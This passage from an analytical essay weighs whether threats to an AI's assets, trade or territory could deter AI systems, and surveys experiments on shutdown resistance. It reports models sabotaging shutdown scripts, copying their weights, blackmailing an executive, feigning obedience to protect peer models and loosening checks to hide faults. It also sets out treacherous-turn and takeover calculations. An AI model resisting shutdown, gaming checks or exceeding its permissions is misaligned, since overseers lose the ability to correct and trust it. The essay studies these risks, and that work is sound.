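The plan also needs an A-corp's assets to be hard to replace. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen model weights in an online folder to DNA in a test tube, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them. An AI outside the system would struggle to rent chips if every seller preferred customers it could sue. But some sellers would prefer not to check who their customers are, so the proposal eventually requires AI agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. Even this would not stop an AI that steals computing time, as the Hugging Face attackers did.

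The AI also has to believe that it will keep its property if it behaves. *How to Count AIs* concedes in a footnote that a human owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and close it, particularly if the AI wanted to spend them on its own projects. A sensible owner might instead let a successful AI use some of the money as it liked, as a kind of salary, but the AI could not count on this because the choice would be the owner's.

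A government that seizes an AI's money can spend it, whereas bombing a city gains the bomber nothing. This makes the threat of confiscation credible, but the promise to leave an obedient AI's money alone less so. Courts that the government can't overrule would make that promise easier to believe, as they do for human investors.

### Trade, territory and clusters for cities

An AI could also have future income to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argued that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would start out in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. If AI systems could own property and enforce contracts, the two sides could make many small deals, and whichever side attacked would lose all future deals.

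Suppose an AI could gain 20 units of value by attacking people, but would lose trade with them worth 1 unit a year for 30 years. The trade is worth more, so the AI holds back. If it later learns to do nearly everything for itself, the trade might be worth only 0.1 units a year, or 3 in total, and the AI would gain by attacking. Nobody can steal future trade or hide it in another country, but it protects people only while they have something useful to offer.

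Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. He wants humans and AI systems to have a border, so that a war between them could be about where the border runs rather than who survives. Antarctica would also make a better hostage than a data centre in Chicago, because an attack there would kill few people. But the AI systems would have to keep most of their computing there, and the territory would give them a base for preparing for war, just as Hezbollah's strongholds gave it a place to store rockets as well as something to lose.

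His third idea adapts Szilard's price list of cities. Before any war, people would publish a list matching each human city to a cluster of computers, so that the AI side would know which cluster it would lose if it destroyed Osaka, for example. The list might limit a war by making retaliation predictable. But it is hard to decide how much computing hardware is equivalent to a city, and an AI could move its work elsewhere before the strike. The match would be fairer if AI systems cared about particular machines, or if developers kept civilian AI systems clearly separate from military ones, as Goldstein also proposes.

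### How models react to shutdown and replacement

All these proposals assume that AI systems will change their behaviour to avoid a loss. Arbel and colleagues offer sceptics an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. Most published experiments instead test whether a model will resist an impending loss.

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it told them that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. In its first experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that this was their only copy and that they would never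 run again.

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models resisted shutdown up to 97 percent of the time, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Oddly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it came in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the results for twelve of the models may mostly be evidence against widespread resistance. According to BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, Google DeepMind researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than a wish to survive.

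The title of Schlatter's paper suggests that many of these models may only have been trying to finish their task. For deterrence, this matters more than whether they have a survival instinct. A model that acts only to finish its task has reason to resist a shutdown that interrupts it, but not one that comes afterwards, so threatening to delete it after the task is finished would not deter it.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes two other tests. Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strong goal and let it find messages saying that a new model would soon replace it. In about 2 percent of runs, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement. Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. When Anthropic also gave them a goal that conflicted with the company's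 plans, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a subtler test, showing a model the same performance figures for a current system and a possible replacement, once while it plays the current system and once while it plays the replacement. The test counts how often the model argues for keeping the current system in the first role and for replacing it in the second. This bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 percent better, and a model could exaggerate the trouble of switching. The pattern looks more like a preference for staying in place that good evidence can weaken than a determination to survive at any cost.

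Developers could in principle also make a model value its survival more, which would give people something to threaten. They might do this with a "persona vector", a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) used one to adjust the misbehaviour of an AI that managed a company's financial records while under threat of shutdown. Anyone with the model's weights could reverse such a change, including a rogue AI that had stolen its own weights.

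### Protecting other models

In experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, AI models behaved in ways that are harder to explain as an effort to finish a task. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one scenario, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models in the study acted to protect themselves and other models, although nobody had asked them to. Their methods included making deliberate errors, changing system settings to disable a shutdown, pretending to obey and copying the other model's weights elsewhere.

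Google DeepMind had found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing how important the model's goal was. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Even without such language, the models could have been acting out a familiar story about loyal machines.

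If models do care about one another, people could threaten one AI by threatening others, and a single copy could no longer dismiss the loss of the rest. But the models in these tests responded to the danger by disobeying, as Anna does to protect Betty.

It is unclear whether newer models behave differently. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all more recent than o1 and o3, so the behaviour is not limited to older models. But o1's 2 percent and the later 97 percent come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged 19 studies of dangerous traits in models released up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence suggests it but has serious limits. None of the studies scored highly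 on how well its results would apply to real use.

### Trading a reward against a penalty

Only a few experiments attach a penalty to a choice, as a threat would. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models picked a number from 1 to 3 to win points. They were told that the highest-scoring number also carried a pain penalty, and the researchers varied its stated severity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, among others, mostly chose the highest-scoring number until the stated pain passed a certain level, then mostly switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was said to be.

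The formula from the first section predicts this switch if the models treated stated pain as a real loss. But the pain existed only as words in the prompt, so the models may have been playing the part of someone who wanted to avoid it. The game does not show that they would give up a valuable goal to avoid a penalty outside the game.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested whether AI agents in a simulated world would obey an instruction to fetch treasure when the path crossed a lethal poison zone. Across the models, the share that obeyed fell from 100 percent when the path was safe to as low as 33 percent when it was poisoned. But three of the larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went for the treasure every time. Threatening such a model with deletion might not stop it from doing something its task required.

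However, the poison punishes obedience, whereas a deterrent threat punishes disobedience. The shutdown tests are even further from deterrence. In them, a model is told that the loss will come unless it resists, so it gains nothing by holding back. A better test would offer a model a forbidden shortcut and separately vary its chance of losing its remaining budget if it took the shortcut and its chance of losing the budget if it didn't. If the model took the shortcut less often as the first chance rose, and more often as the second rose, that would be good evidence that a hostage could restrain it.

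### Fear of loss as a reason to hide

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that penalties will work on AI agents, which don't value money or freedom by default. He also thinks making them value either could be dangerous. An AI that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds that a system with strong incentives to preserve itself might hide its defects.

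DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, imagines an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening an accuracy check, which would hide the original fault. A human scientist who did this would be risking their career, but the AI has no career to lose, and anything its managers later do to the model is engineering rather than punishment. DeBardeleben concludes that one system should not propose, approve and audit the same action. Separating these roles is deterrence by denial, so it doesn't require the AI to fear anything.

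Arbel and colleagues don't propose to make AI systems value money for its own sake, since any system with a goal already has a use for money. An A-corp, their proposed company run by AI systems, can pursue its goals after a particular copy stops running, as long as the company survives. If the systems in it came to care about the company's survival rather than their own, an engineer could switch off one copy without resistance. But a system that needs its assets still has a reason to hide anything that might make it lose them, whatever it thinks about survival.

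Suppose an A-corp has assets worth 100 and could gain 10 by breaking the law, with a 30 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. The expected loss is 30, so it obeys. If it can spend 5 on hiding the violation and cut that chance to 3 percent, the expected cost falls to 8, which is less than the gain, so it breaks the law. With 200 in assets, the expected cost rises to 11 and it obeys again. Larger assets can therefore restore deterrence even when hiding is cheap.

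Having more to lose also gives an A-corp more reason to hide its mistakes. Kolt observes that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which no threat can deter. Once an A-corp has made such a mistake, it can only report it or hide it. If discovery would mean losing all its assets, cutting the chance of discovery from 30 to 3 percent is worth 27 to a company with 100 in assets and 54 to one with 200. Human law has the same problem with hit-and-run drivers, and deals with it partly by punishing the escape more heavily than the accident. A-corps would need a similar rule, with a light penalty for mistakes they report promptly.

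Developers can also make models less likely to resist shutdown by making it less of a loss. According to Arbel and colleagues, Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. The promise works only if a model cares about its weights rather than something else, such as its current conversation. If it works, developers give up a possible hostage, because a model that expects people to preserve it has less to fear from being switched off. That seems a good exchange for today's systems, since developers can still switch them off, and a model that accepts shutdown is more useful to them than one that fears it.

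### Assets that add to an AI's power

An AI strong enough to take what it wants would have little reason to fear losing what people gave it. It might obey the law for years while its A-corp grew, then attack once it expected to win. AI safety researchers call this a "treacherous turn". The A-corp could bring this on sooner by giving the AI money and compute that it could not otherwise have acquired openly.

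Giving an A-corp more to lose could make it more likely to attack if it can use the extra wealth to improve its chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover would gain it 1,000, while a failed one would cost it everything it owns. If it owns 100, it should hold back unless its chance of success is above about 9 percent. If it owns 200, that threshold rises to about 17 percent. But if the extra 100 buys enough chips and allies to raise its chance of success from 8 percent to 20, it goes from having good reason to hold back to having good reason to attack. Compute can be used for both attack and defence, whereas American threats against a Soviet city did not turn the city into a weapon against the United States.

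Arbel and colleagues reply that an ambitious AI would try to acquire resources anyway, and that it is better for this to happen where courts can see and confiscate them. A lawful way to get rich also makes rebellion less attractive. In an economy with many A-corps, many AI systems would profit from the law and might help defend it against an AI that broke it.

This reply is strongest when no single company is much more powerful than the rest. It is weaker if several could gain by attacking together, or if one improved too quickly for the others to stop it. Governments could limit how large an A-corp may grow until it has a long record of good conduct. Arbel and colleagues suggest this in response to a related worry, that AI systems will gradually displace people from power. A cap limits both the AI's means of attack and what it has to lose, so it helps only if extra assets add more to the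 AI's strength than to its caution.

### If AI systems have welfare

Arbel and colleagues say their plan does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It treats them as systems that pursue goals, and a fine can influence such a system even if it feels nothing. But if AI systems have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them, people need a better justification for threatening them than that the threats work.

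Taking an A-corp's money would punish every AI in it, including those that had no part in the crime or tried to prevent it. Employees also suffer when a court ruins a human company, but they can look for another job or sue. An AI worker would have no legal existence outside the company and might stop running when the money ran out. If it has welfare, its position is close to that of the families whose homes Israel demolishes, except that those families can appeal to a court and it could not.

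Another objection is that developers would be creating the fear that lets people threaten an AI, whereas Cold War planners found Soviet citizens already living in cities. If a model in the pain game avoids stated pain only because it is playing a part, the threat may fail when the stakes are real. If it avoids pain because it would actually suffer, carrying out the threat would hurt it.

Rewards are easier to defend than penalties because withholding a payment leaves the AI no worse off than if nobody had offered it. An AI that expects to earn 50 for a year of good conduct has the same reason to behave as one that expects to lose 50 for bad conduct. But people would have to keep paying for as long as they wanted the AI to behave, and the AI would have to believe that they would.
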